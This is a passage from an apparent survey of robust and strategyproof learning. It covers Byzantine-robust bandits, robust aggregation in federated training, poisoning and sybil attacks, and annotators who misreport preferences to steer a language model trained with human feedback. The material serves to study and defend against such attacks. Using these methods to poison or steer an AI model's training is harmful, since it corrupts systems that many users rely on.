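Agents can also share their raw results. Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, have each agent collect its neighbours' average rewards for every option, discard the highest and lowest, and average the rest. They build on Gupta and colleagues' single-learner algorithm, so no option is ever dropped for good. The agents must know an upper limit on the Byzantine share of their neighbours, and it must be below one half. If that limit is β, the regret of each honest agent is roughly

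(log T)/((1 − 2β)v)

times that of learning alone, where v is the number of agents that share results in the smallest neighbourhood. The number of liars no longer adds to the regret directly. However, the extra logarithm is about 14 in a million rounds. With β = 0.2 and 25 agents in each neighbourhood, it cancels nearly all of the benefit, while with 1,000 agents the regret is about 40 times lower than for learning alone. (An earlier algorithm by Zhu and colleagues improved on learning alone only by a constant factor, however many agents took part.)

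Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, find exactly how much harm the liars do in *linear bandits*. In these problems, d numbers describe each option and its average reward is a fixed weighted sum of them, so what an agent learns about one option helps it judge the others. A central server keeps a list of options that might still be the best and divides the work of trying them among the agents. Each agent sends back its estimate of the weights. The server combines the estimates in a way that resists outliers, widens its margin of error to allow for the liars, and removes the options that are still clearly worse.

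An agent that learns alone for k rounds has regret of order √(dk). Mitra and colleagues reduce this to

(β + 1/√N) × √(dk)

for each honest agent, ignoring logarithms, and prove that no algorithm can do better. With 100 agents, 5 of them hostile, regret is about 6.7 times lower than for learning alone. With 10,000 agents and the same hostile share it is about 17 times lower, and it can never be more than 20 times lower, because the β term doesn't shrink as the group grows.

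The β term is β√(d/k) per round, the same form as Qiao and Valiant's β/√k for untrusted batches. Christiano's extra regret per round is larger, of order √(β/k), but he lets losses change arbitrarily, while Mitra and colleagues assume that all honest agents face the same fixed rewards, with random noise of a known kind, and that the server knows β.

Their regret grows only like √k, even though the hostile agents can lie without limit in every round. A single learner, by contrast, must lose reward of order C when an attacker has a corruption budget of C. Both results hold because the server receives true reports from a majority of agents in every round, so the attacker can never concentrate its lies in a period when they outnumber the true reports.

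*Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the agents' reports. This method also tolerates any share of hostile agents below one half. Its regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4), which grows faster than √T, but the agents communicate only about √T times, or 1,000 times in a million rounds. They can also keep their data private by adding noise to what they send.

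### Rankings and fake clicks

A shopping site learns from clicks much as a bandit algorithm learns from rewards. Shoppers mostly look at the top of the page, so the site gets little information about products it ranks low. Click farms exploit this by having fake users click on a product until it reaches the top, where real shoppers see it. This can push popular products down to where few shoppers look, so the site gets little evidence to correct the mistake.

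Golrezaei and colleagues designed ranking algorithms for site operators who don't know which users are fake or how many there are. MIT Sloan (2020) describes the main idea as running several copies of a learning algorithm, some more cautious than others. A cautious copy needs more evidence before it changes the ranking. Suppose one copy moves a product up once the product leads by 100 clicks, and another requires a lead of 1,000. A click farm that can produce 300 clicks can mislead the first copy but not the second. If there are no fake clicks, the first copy finds the right ranking sooner.

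Lykouris and colleagues also ran copies of an algorithm to cope with an unknown amount of corruption, but in their method only the less-used copies correct the others. In the ranking algorithm, information passes both ways, so the copies can be used together to determine how cautious the site needs to be. The algorithm also makes some choices at random, which further limits the damage fake users can do.

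## Can one shared decision be made well when some participants lie?

A shop that shows everyone the same front page makes one decision for all its customers. So does a company that trains a single model on data from many phones and installs it on all of them. Christiano's learner protects honest users by using each user's own reports to choose whose advice reaches that user. It can't do this if everyone has to receive the same decision.

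In the usual version of the problem, a server holds a model, which is a list of numbers called parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to all N participants.
2. Each honest participant works out how its own loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the *gradient*. The participant moves the model a small step in the opposite direction, which reduces its loss, and sends back the result.
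3. Each hostile participant sends whatever the attacker likes.
4. The server combines the N messages into the next model.

If the server averages the participants' values, a single liar can choose the outcome. Suppose the model has one parameter, and four honest participants send 1, 2, 4 and 7, which average 3.5. If the fifth participant sends 86, the average of all five is 20. If it sends 4,986, the average is 1,000.

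### Replacements for the average

A *robust aggregation rule* combines the messages in a way that a few extreme ones can't move far. Five of these rules appear in most of the research:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the q largest and q smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Here q is 1.
- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. With one parameter, it is the ordinary median.
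- *Krum* gives each message a score, the sum of its squared distances to its N − q − 2 nearest neighbours, and picks the message with the lowest score. In the example, each message has two such neighbours.
- *Centred clipping* starts from a guess, usually the previous round's result, and moves it by the average of the messages' differences from it. It first shortens any difference that exceeds a limit. In the example, the guess is 3 and the limit is 2.

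| Rule | Result if the liar sends 86 | Result if the liar sends −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | −197.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.33 | 2.33 |
| Geometric median | 4 | 2 |
| Krum | 2 | 2 |
| Centred clipping | 3.4 | 2.6 |

All five rules give results fairly close to the honest average of 3.5, but none matches it. A plausible lie can do more harm than an extreme one. For example, if the liar sends 5.5, Krum picks that message because it is close to both 4 and 7.

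The two medians can differ when there are several parameters. Suppose three participants each want to raise a different parameter by 1, so they send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so no parameter changes. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

### Regret that grows in every round

Dong and colleagues study what these rules can guarantee when losses arrive round by round and may follow any pattern. They call a rule a *robust bounded aggregation rule* if its result always satisfies

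distance from the honest average ≤ C × ζ

where ζ is the distance from the honest average to the honest message furthest from it, and C is a constant that depends on the rule and on β. All five rules above qualify, although centred clipping does so only for β up to 0.1. For the trimmed mean, C is 0 when there are no attackers, 0.94 when β is 0.2 and 3.5 when β is 0.4. For the geometric median, the corresponding values are 2, 2.7 and 6. The geometric median's constant doesn't fall to zero because a median can differ from the average even when everyone is honest.

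Regret here is the honest participants' average loss, summed over all rounds, minus what the best fixed model would have cost them. Dong and colleagues assume that the losses are smooth and bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least μ, and that no honest gradient is further than σ from the honest average gradient. With steps proportional to 1/√T, they prove that regret is at most

a term of order √T + (2/μ)C²σ²T

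The first term is of order log T when the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. If nobody is hostile and the server takes the plain average, only the first term remains. With attackers, the bound is linear in T for either choice of step size.

A counterexample with three participants shows that the linear term is real. Participant 1 has a loss of ½(w − σ)² in every round and participant 2 has a loss of ½(w + σ)², so they would like the model w to be σ and −σ respectively. The best compromise is w = 0, with an average loss of ½σ². Participant 3 is hostile. Suppose the server uses the geometric median and starts at w = σ:

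1. Participant 1 is satisfied, so it sends back σ.
2. Participant 2 asks for a slightly lower value, σ − 2ησ, where η is the step size.
3. Participant 3 also sends σ. Two of the three messages now agree, so the median is σ and the model doesn't move.

In every round, participant 1 loses nothing and participant 2 loses 2σ², for an average of σ². Regret therefore grows by ½σ² per round and reaches ½σ²T after T rounds. The theorem's limit here is about 32σ² per round, so its constants are loose, but the linear growth is unavoidable.

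The attacker only copies an honest participant, so it never sends anything suspicious. The losses in the example also stay the same over time, so the harm comes entirely from the disagreement between the two honest participants. Dong and colleagues describe similar attacks on the other rules.

Some linear regret is inevitable for any server here, because it receives the same messages in two cases that have different best models. The best model for the honest pair is 0 if participant 3 is the liar, but σ if participant 2 is the liar and participant 3 really does have the same loss as participant 1. The server's safest choice is σ/2, which adds σ²/8 to the regret each round in either case.

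### One model each

The regret of Christiano's learner on H grows more slowly than T, even though he also allows arbitrary losses and a coordinated attacker. He uses the same benchmark, the best single choice for all the honest participants. Unlike a learner that must make one shared decision, his knows which participant it is serving and can choose differently for each.

In the three-participant example, a learner with this freedom can give σ to participants 1 and 3 and −σ to participant 2. All three then have zero loss, so the honest pair does at least as well as the benchmark whichever two are honest, and the learner does not need to identify the liar. Even if each participant learned alone, the liar could not make anyone's regret grow in proportion to T.

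A shared model can still be better for participants with little data, because learning alone is slow at first. But the shared model's extra loss per round stays roughly constant, while the average regret of a participant who learns alone keeps falling. Sharing therefore becomes less attractive the longer each participant uses the system, unless the honest participants agree closely.

### Lies too small to notice in one round

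Now suppose the honest participants do agree, because they all draw their data from the same source. They still send different messages in each round, since each bases its gradient on a small random sample, and an attacker can make false messages look like part of this random variation.

Suppose 80 honest participants measure the same slope with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and 20 liars all report a value 0.5 below the truth. No single false report looks unusual, because about 31 per cent of the honest reports are even lower. Yet the median of all 100 reports is about 0.32 too low. This error matters little early in training, when slopes are steep. As the model improves, the true slope becomes smaller than 0.32, and the median has the wrong sign.

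Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that many methods can't overcome such attacks. Their theorem covers any method whose result would be the same if someone shuffled the senders' names in every round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum, because each of these looks only at the current round's messages. If σ² is now the variance of the honest noise, some problems leave every such method with an error of at least order βσ²/μ, however long it runs. (The proof needs enough liars, about 59 for a million rounds.)

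The same limit applies to every method if the attacker can control different participants in each round, because a participant's history then can't be used to predict its next message. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification.

### Using each participant's history

Honest errors are independent from round to round, so they mostly cancel over time, but a consistent lie does not. In the example, averaging each participant's last 100 reports reduces the standard deviation of honest errors from 1 to 0.1. A lie of 0.5 is then five standard deviations from the truth. To stay as hard to detect as before, the liars would have to reduce their lie to 0.05, which would shift the median by only about 0.03.

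*Momentum* has this effect without requiring anyone to store old messages. Each honest participant keeps a running average m of its gradients and updates it in every round:

new m = ν × (current gradient) + (1 − ν) × (old m)

With ν = 0.01, this averages roughly the last 100 gradients. The participant uses m in place of the current gradient. Some of the averaged gradients come from earlier versions of the model, so the average stays accurate only if the model changes slowly.

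When honest losses are independent draws from one distribution, Dong and colleagues prove that momentum combined with any robust bounded rule makes the expected regret sublinear. It is of order √T if the step size and ν are both proportional to 1/√T, and of order log T if both shrink in proportion to 1/t. These bounds include the factor

σ²/h + hC²σ²

where h is the number of honest participants. The first term falls as more of them join, but the second rises. This rise may only reflect the proof, which replaces the largest honest deviation with the sum of all of them.

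Two more examples show that the result needs both momentum and the absence of lasting disagreement among honest participants. In the first, there is no lasting disagreement, but the participants do not use momentum. Each honest participant tosses a coin in every round to decide whether its loss is ½(w − σ)² or ½(w + σ)². A liar who always pulls towards σ succeeds unless both coins select the second loss, which happens a quarter of the time. The model's expected position is then σ/2 instead of 0, and regret is at least σ²T/8. In the second example, the honest participants use momentum but always disagree, as in the original counterexample. Regret is again ½σ²T, because averaging over time does not remove a permanent difference.

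Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with 30 participants, five of them hostile. On a simple prediction task where everyone had similar data, the robust rules had roughly linear regret under the strongest attack, and adding momentum made it sublinear. When participants had different data, regret was linear even without an attack, and momentum sometimes increased it.

Karimireddy and colleagues also combine momentum with robust aggregation, and they allow losses that are not bowl-shaped, as in neural networks. They measure progress by the average squared length of the gradient, which should approach zero as the model settles. In their bound, this quantity is of order

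√((σ²/T)(β + 1/N))

The bound goes to zero as T grows, so there is no longer a permanent error. But extra participants help less than they would without an attack. With β = 0.2 and 25 participants, the bound is about 2.4 times higher than if everyone were honest, and adding unlimited participants would reduce it by only about 9 per cent. In image recognition tests with 25 participants, momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases. But the guarantee for centred clipping covers only β up to 0.1 and includes a constant of 4,000, so the experiments are better evidence of its usefulness than the theorem.

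The server can also keep the history itself. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), the server adds up each participant's gradients over a short period and a long one. It finds a participant whose total is close to those of more than half of all participants, then permanently removes anyone whose total is too far from that one. Over n rounds, honest totals drift apart by about √n, while a consistent lie grows in proportion to n. If honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 per round, their totals have a standard deviation of 10 after 100 rounds, while a lie of 0.5 per round has added 50.

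The training method SafeguardSGD works as long as fewer than half of the participants are hostile. With suitable thresholds, it almost certainly never removes an honest participant. A liar can avoid removal only by lying so little that training hardly slows down. If a share β of the N participants is hostile, training takes roughly β² + 1/N times as many rounds as it would with one participant alone. With 100 participants and β = 0.2, training is about 20 times faster than with one participant, compared with 100 times faster if everyone is honest.

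Karimireddy and colleagues object that this proof assumes the noise from honest participants has a fixed limit, which may not hold in real training, and that permanent removal is risky. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their result also holds, up to logarithmic factors, if large errors are possible but very rare. That covers normally distributed noise, but not the frequent large errors that can occur when some kinds of data are scarce.

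Reducing the noise also helps in games. *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025) considers groups of agents whose losses depend on one another's decisions. Its algorithm combines robust aggregation with a different way of reducing noise, and its expected regret, which excludes the hostile agents' decisions, grows sublinearly.

### The error that honest differences leave behind

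If honest participants had different data, SafeguardSGD would eventually remove those whose data was unusual. They would differ from the majority in the same direction round after round, just as a liar does.

No method can avoid this problem entirely. In their paper on varied data, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the final error can be at least of order βG²/μ, where G² is the variance of the honest participants' gradients. This *error floor* does not depend on the number of rounds or how much data each participant has.

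*Robust Distributed Learning* makes the limit more precise. Earlier analyses assumed that honest gradients differ by at most a fixed amount for every possible model, which fails even for fitting a straight line. The paper instead lets their variance grow with the honest average gradient:

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² × (length of their average)²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee anything unless β is below 1/(2 + B²). Below this limit, the worst-case error is at least

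(G²/8μ) × β/(1 − (2 + B²)β)

To defeat every algorithm, attackers must make up at least half of the participants when B = 0, but only a third when B = 1. For β = 0.2, the factor multiplying G²/8μ is 0.33 when B² = 0, 0.5 when B² = 1 and 1 when B² = 2. At the same β, there is no guarantee once B² reaches 3.

An attacker who controls only 20 of 100 participants can prevent the server from choosing a good model. Suppose 60 participants barely care which model the server chooses, 20 care strongly and want w = 0, and another 20 care just as strongly and want w = 1,000. One of these groups of 20 is hostile, but the server can't tell which. Because the other 60 are almost indifferent, the best model for the honest participants is close to whatever the honest group of 20 wants. The server therefore can't choose between 0 and 1,000, even though 80 per cent of the participants are honest. In this example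 B² is almost exactly 3, so the limit on β is 0.2.

The floor disappears if a single model can suit every honest participant perfectly. Their gradients are then all zero at that model, so G = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that models with many more parameters than they need can often fit everyone's data. The honest messages become more alike as training goes on, so lies become easier to detect. The limit of 1/(2 + B²) still applies, so the participants' disagreement must not grow too fast away from the best model.

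### Mixing the messages first

When G is not zero, a good rule can still keep the error close to the floor. Medians and Krum often do much worse, because they favour typical participants and ignore the rest. To fix this, Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing*, in which the server divides the messages into random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the honest variance falls by half.

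They tested this against their copying attack, with five hostile participants out of 25. Bucketing raised accuracy from 37 to 53 per cent for Krum, from 64 to 79 per cent for the coordinate-wise median and from 79 to 91 per cent for the geometric median. Plain averaging reached 93 per cent with or without bucketing.

Bucketing can also increase the attackers' share. Twenty-five messages form 13 groups, and if the five false ones land in different groups, they contaminate 38 per cent of the averages, although they are only 20 per cent of the messages. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that bucketing reduces the differences between honest messages only on average, so an attacker can do most of its damage in rounds when the random groups turn out badly. The paper instead replaces each message with the average of the messages nearest to it. This gives a guarantee for every round, and in the paper's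 experiments it estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing.

### When the plain average is safer

Plain averaging did best against the copying attack because the attacker sent genuine messages. The same is true in the three-participant counterexample. If the liar copies participant 1 and the server averages, the model settles at σ/3 and regret is σ²/18 per round, a ninth of what it is with the median. A liar who knew that the server was averaging could do far more damage with other messages.

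Some attackers control their data but not the software that computes their messages. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in networks without a server, where each participant combines its own model with its neighbours' models. The hostile participants follow the procedure correctly but train on false labels. In one experiment, each of ten participants had images of a single digit, and one of them labelled its digit b as 9 − b.

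Peng and colleagues compare robust rules with a *weighted mean* whose weights give every participant the same total influence on the network. When the honest participants' data differ a lot, the weighted mean's error is proportional to β². The error of the best robust rule of a common type is instead proportional to the square of the largest hostile share in any honest participant's neighbourhood, where a neighbourhood includes the participant itself.

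In one test network, a hostile participant is linked to all nine others, who are otherwise connected in a line. The hostile share is 10 per cent overall, but a third in the group made up of a participant at either end of the line and its two neighbours. The formulas then differ by a factor of about 11, ignoring constants. In experiments on this network, the weighted mean was the most accurate method when data differed strongly between participants, while several robust rules became much less accurate. When everyone had similar data, robust rules did better. The weighted mean can also be more accurate than robust rules when hostile participants cut the honest ones off from each other.

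The result depends on false labels having a limited effect. Peng and colleagues assume that a poisoned gradient can differ from the honest average by only a bounded amount. Their comparison applies when this bound is similar in size to the differences among honest participants. Neither condition holds for an attacker who can send arbitrary messages.

### Choosing whom to listen to

In a network without a server, an attacker can tell different lies to different participants. It can also flood participants with messages if they accept whatever arrives. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) prevents flooding by having each participant request models from a few others, chosen at random in every round, so the attacker can't decide how many of its models an honest participant receives. Each participant uses a robust rule to combine the models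 it receives with its own. Participants also use momentum.

The random sample has to be large enough that hostile participants almost never form a majority of it. According to El Mrini and colleagues' formula, if β is 0.2 and training lasts 1,000 rounds, about 300 requests per participant per round are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability in a network of 1,000. In a network of a million, the number rises only to about 400, whereas asking everyone would take almost a million.

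In tests on two image datasets with up to 20 per cent of participants hostile, the method was about as accurate as one in which all participants exchanged models with each other. The error floor remains because the bound includes a term proportional to G² and to the largest hostile share a sample is likely to contain. Random requests don't protect against an attacker who can open enough accounts to become the majority of the network.

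### Sharing only with similar participants

Grouping similar participants is a compromise between one model for everyone and one model each. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025) applies this idea to machines, such as drones, that learn how they respond to their controls while operating. A server groups machines that behave alike. Each group then estimates a common model using a robust rule, and each machine bases its controls on that model.

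A machine that learns alone has regret of order √(dT), where d reflects the complexity of its controls. For a machine in a group with m honest members, the regret is roughly

√(dT/m) + λ√(dT) + (sorting error) × T + (differences within the group) × T

The first term is the benefit of sharing data. The second is the harm hostile machines do, and λ depends on the robust rule. The sorting error shrinks exponentially as each machine collects more data, but the last term is the linear error from giving one model to machines that aren't identical.

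The bound depends heavily on the choice of rule. For the trimmed mean, λ is roughly the ratio of hostile to honest machines. With 25 honest machines and 2 hostile ones, the first two terms add up to 0.28√(dT), ignoring constants, so regret is about 3.6 times lower than for learning alone. For the two medians, the proved value of λ does not shrink when there are few attackers, so the bound shows no benefit from sharing unless the server mixes the messages first.

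The linear term eventually outweighs any such benefit. If d is 100 and differences within the group add 0.01 to the regret at each step, that term by itself exceeds the regret of learning alone after about a million steps. A machine could leave the group before then and rely on its own data.

The guarantee also requires an honest majority in every group. Hostile machines could imitate the members of one small group and take it over, even if they were a small minority overall. Fallah and colleagues leave this attack for future work, but suggest initially assigning machines to groups partly at random so that attackers can't all gather in one group.

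## What if contributors are self-interested rather than malicious?

The attackers considered so far will send anything that does harm, but many people misreport out of self-interest and don't want the system to fail. A guest who thinks a hotel deserves 7 out of 10, and sees that its average is 5, may give it a 10 to bring the average closer to their own view. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) describes how some weather forecasters report a 5 per cent chance of rain as 25 per cent, because people don't like to be surprised by rain and the forecasters want to keep their audience.

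A system can make honesty the best way for self-interested contributors to get what they want. A rule for combining reports is *strategyproof* if no contributor can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. This property depends on what contributors want, so it may offer no protection against someone who only wants to do harm.

### Five numbers on a line

Suppose five annotators rate how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10. Their true preferences are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which average 5.

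If the system uses the average, the annotator who wants 7 can report 10 and raise the result to 5.6. The one who wants 3 can report 0 and lower it to 4.4. If all five keep adjusting their reports in response to each other, they can end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The average is then 4, and nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own report, but we can learn little from the reports about what anyone wants.

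The median of the true numbers is 4. The annotator who wants 7 can't raise the median by reporting 10, because 7 is already above it. Reporting less than 4 would only move the median further from 7. The same holds in reverse for annotators who want less than 4.

The median is strategyproof here because preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite value and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. The result also holds for groups, so no group can coordinate its reports in a way that benefits every member.

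However, the result fails if an annotator can open extra accounts. If the annotator who wants 7 opens two more and reports 7 from each, the median becomes 7. The result also fails if annotators want something else. For example, someone who gets a bonus whenever their own report is the median should report 4, whatever they believe. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), Hao and Duan study annotators with a similar motive and find that they all converge on the same number, which can be any number.

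If the annotator who wants 7 were purely hostile and the others wanted 2, 3, 4 and 9, the median would still be between 3 and 4, but the average could be anywhere from 3.6 to 5.6.

### How one annotator can steer a language model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators choose the better of two answers, and developers train a language model to give the kind of answer the annotators prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who lie about their preferences to influence the trained model. The paper models each annotator's satisfaction with an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's d features, and the developers try to maximise the average satisfaction.

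Their simplest example has two annotators and two possible answers, each scored on two features that we can call detail and politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on politeness. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about politeness.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true satisfaction | 0.50 | 0.75 |
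| Second annotator's true satisfaction | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First annotator's satisfaction if they claim to dislike politeness | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the developers see after this lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The lie makes the developers choose B. A similar lie works against a method that tries to satisfy the least satisfied annotator.

An annotator who lies out of self-interest can harm others much more than they benefit. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to each of ten annotators and nothing to an eleventh, who would get 0.01 from answer B. B also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to care about that feature ten times as much as the others care about anything, B can narrowly win. The ten each lose 1, and the eleventh gains 0.01. This attack works only if the system lets one person report a preference about as strong as everyone else's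 combined.

### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method, however much data it uses, can leave annotators with as little as 1/N of the best possible total satisfaction, where N is the number of annotators.

Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is to follow one fixed voter. Suppose this voter values option X at 1 and Y at just under 1, while 99 others value Y at 1 and X at 0. The rule picks X, for a total value of 1, although Y would have given almost 100. A rule that only chooses between two fixed options can also be strategyproof, but both options may be worthless to everyone. Random mixtures of these rules have the same worst case.

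This result doesn't apply to the median because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that developers can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. In the example with two annotators, the developers could then maximise both detail and politeness, and the first annotator would gain nothing by claiming to dislike politeness. The assumption is strong because an answer can't usually be both very detailed and very short.

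Their algorithm, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has three steps:

1. Estimate the weight each annotator gives to each feature, with a margin of error. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, which picks the weights that best explain the annotator's choices.)
2. Take the median weight for each feature, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins.
3. Choose the model that gives the highest satisfaction in the worst of these cases.

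If the developers knew the reported weights exactly, this would be strategyproof. But they have to estimate the weights from k comparisons per annotator, so a liar can still gain an amount of order √(d/k), multiplied by a factor that grows when the comparisons reveal little about some of the model's possible behaviours. The comparisons have to be informative about all of these behaviours, rather than just the best one as in ordinary guarantees, because a lie could push the model toward any of them.

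When annotators are honest, the shortfall in average satisfaction is of order

√(d/N) + N√(d/k)

leaving out logarithms and a similar factor for how informative the comparisons are. The two terms are equal when k = N³. That is 1,000 comparisons each for ten annotators, but a million each for 100.

The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average as more annotators join, which happens if opinions are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 per cent love it, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so the model should have more of the feature, but the median stays at −0.1 however many annotators join.

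We can treat a purely hostile annotator as someone whose true preferences are the opposite of everyone else's. The limit on what an honest annotator could gain by lying still holds, because it applies whatever the others report. A single hostile annotator can reverse the decision on a feature only if the others are almost evenly split. But a hostile majority decides every feature, and the guarantee on average satisfaction counts the hostile annotators' wishes too. Research on poisoned preference data instead assumes a limit on the share of false comparisons.

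### Experts who want influence

Some contributors care less about the result than about their own standing. FiveThirtyEight, an American website that combined election polls, published ratings of pollsters and gave more weight to those with better records. Roughgarden and Schrijvers ask how experts behave when they want as much weight as possible. In each round, every expert reports the probability of an event. The learner then sees whether the event happened and updates the experts' weights with the multiplicative weights algorithm.

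Whether honesty pays depends on how the learner measures errors. Take an expert who believes that an event has a 49 per cent chance.

| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (the truth) | 0.4998 | 0.2499 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With squared error, an expert who believes an event has a 0.49 probability does best by reporting 0.49. With absolute error, the same expert does better by reporting 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, their true beliefs average 0.745, but the reports the learner sees, 0 and 1, average 0.5. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, with absolute error, no algorithm that meets some mild conditions can guarantee sublinear regret. The best randomised algorithm they found has up to 2.62 times the loss of the best expert in the long run.

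Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that an expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight leaves their influence unchanged. Even squared error can then reward an expert for lying. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 50 per cent chance, and two other experts report 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The expert therefore gains by reporting a probability slightly above 0.5. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the best report is about 0.53, although it raises the expert's expected share only from 0.3855 to 0.3857.

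Their solution is the update described earlier for specialists, which keeps the shares adding up to 1 without rescaling. An expert's next share then falls in direct proportion to their own squared error, so they maximize their expected share by reporting what they actually believe. The regret bound is the same as for ordinary multiplicative weights. In tests on forecasts of American football games, the two methods performed almost identically when given the same reports.

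This rule is truthful for experts who think only about the next round. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method with sublinear regret that is also truthful for experts who plan ahead. For each past round, the learner picks one expert at random and gives them a penalty point with a probability of ½ plus a quarter of their loss in that round. It follows the expert with the fewest points, then draws all the points again before the next decision. As long as an expert believes that the rounds are independent, lying in any round only makes them more likely to get a point. Ignoring a factor of log T, regret is of order √(TM) instead of √(T log M), which is about 12 times higher with 1,000 experts.

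A standard algorithm may be enough to keep self-interested experts nearly honest. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), experts who plan ahead under one common method have no reason to report predictions that differ from their true beliefs by more than the order of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 0.01.

### Reweighting annotators

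Hao and Duan apply the same idea to people who help train language models. Each annotator reports the probability that one answer is better than another, and the system averages the reports, weighted by annotator. Customers' experience later shows which answer was better, and the system updates the weights with the multiplicative weights algorithm, using each annotator's mean squared error as the loss.

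Annotators who want to maximize their total weight over time do best by being honest. Regret relative to the most accurate annotator is then at most 3√(T ln N / 2), or about 455 for N = 100 annotators over T = 10,000 rounds. The plain average and the median have linear regret in the worst case, because neither uses annotators' past accuracy.

Freeman and colleagues' objection applies here too, since the system divides the weights by their total before using them. Annotators paid in proportion to their raw weight do best by reporting honestly, but those who want influence over the answer can still gain slightly by lying.

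Newcomers can catch up, but slowly. In a system with 50 annotators and 10,000 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives about 2,500 rounds for a newcomer to overtake an annotator who has 100 times as much weight and a mean squared error 0.1 higher.

Purely hostile annotators do limited damage here because the system treats them like any other inaccurate annotators, and the regret bound for multiplicative weights doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

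The more important assumption is that the system can find out the truth independently. Hao and Duan (2026) consider traffic reports, which a platform can later check against road sensors. A system that asks annotators which of two essays is better has no such check. If it relies on other users' ratings instead, an attacker can falsify those too. Estimating the truth from the annotators' own reports doesn't solve the problem either, because annotators can then increase their weight by agreeing with the majority.

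### When only accepted reports pay

Suppose a program on a blockchain needs the price of a commodity but can't look it up. It gets a report from each of two accounts, one honest and one adversarial, but can't distinguish them. The honest report is within Δ of the true price. If the two reports are far apart, the program has to reject both, so an adversary who wants to stop it from working can always do so.

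*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) points out that attackers often have a reason to avoid having their reports rejected. A program that collects price reports pays only for those it accepts, and a false price is useful to the attacker only if the program accepts it. The attacker therefore wants both a large error and a high chance of acceptance. The program first commits to a maximum distance between reports, and the attacker then decides how far to stray from the truth. If the program accepts the reports, it can use their midpoint as its estimate.

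The table shows the attacker's best choice when all honest errors up to Δ are equally likely and the threshold is 2Δ, the furthest apart two honest reports could be. The attacker maximises log(mean squared error) + w × log(chance of acceptance), where w measures how much it values acceptance. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues use w = 5 as an example.

| Value of acceptance, w | Attacker's distance from the truth | Chance of acceptance | Typical error if accepted |
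|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Δ | 100% | 0.58Δ |
| 1 | 2.1Δ | 45% | 1.3Δ |
| 0 | Almost 3Δ | Almost 0 | Almost 2Δ |

With w = 5, the program always gets an answer, and its typical error is the same as that of the honest report alone, even without an honest majority. With w = 1, it gets an answer less than half of the time. A designer who prefers a rough answer to none could raise the threshold.

A sequel, also called *Game of Coding* (2024), proves that adding sybils doesn't help the attacker. There is still one honest account, but the attacker can control any number of others. The program accepts the reports if the highest and lowest are close enough, and uses their midpoint.

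Suppose the honest account reports 0 and every sybil reports 1. The midpoint is 0.5 whether there is one sybil or 99, while the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. Spreading out the sybils' reports doesn't move the midpoint further, because reports between the two extremes don't change it and a false report on the other side of the honest one pulls it back.

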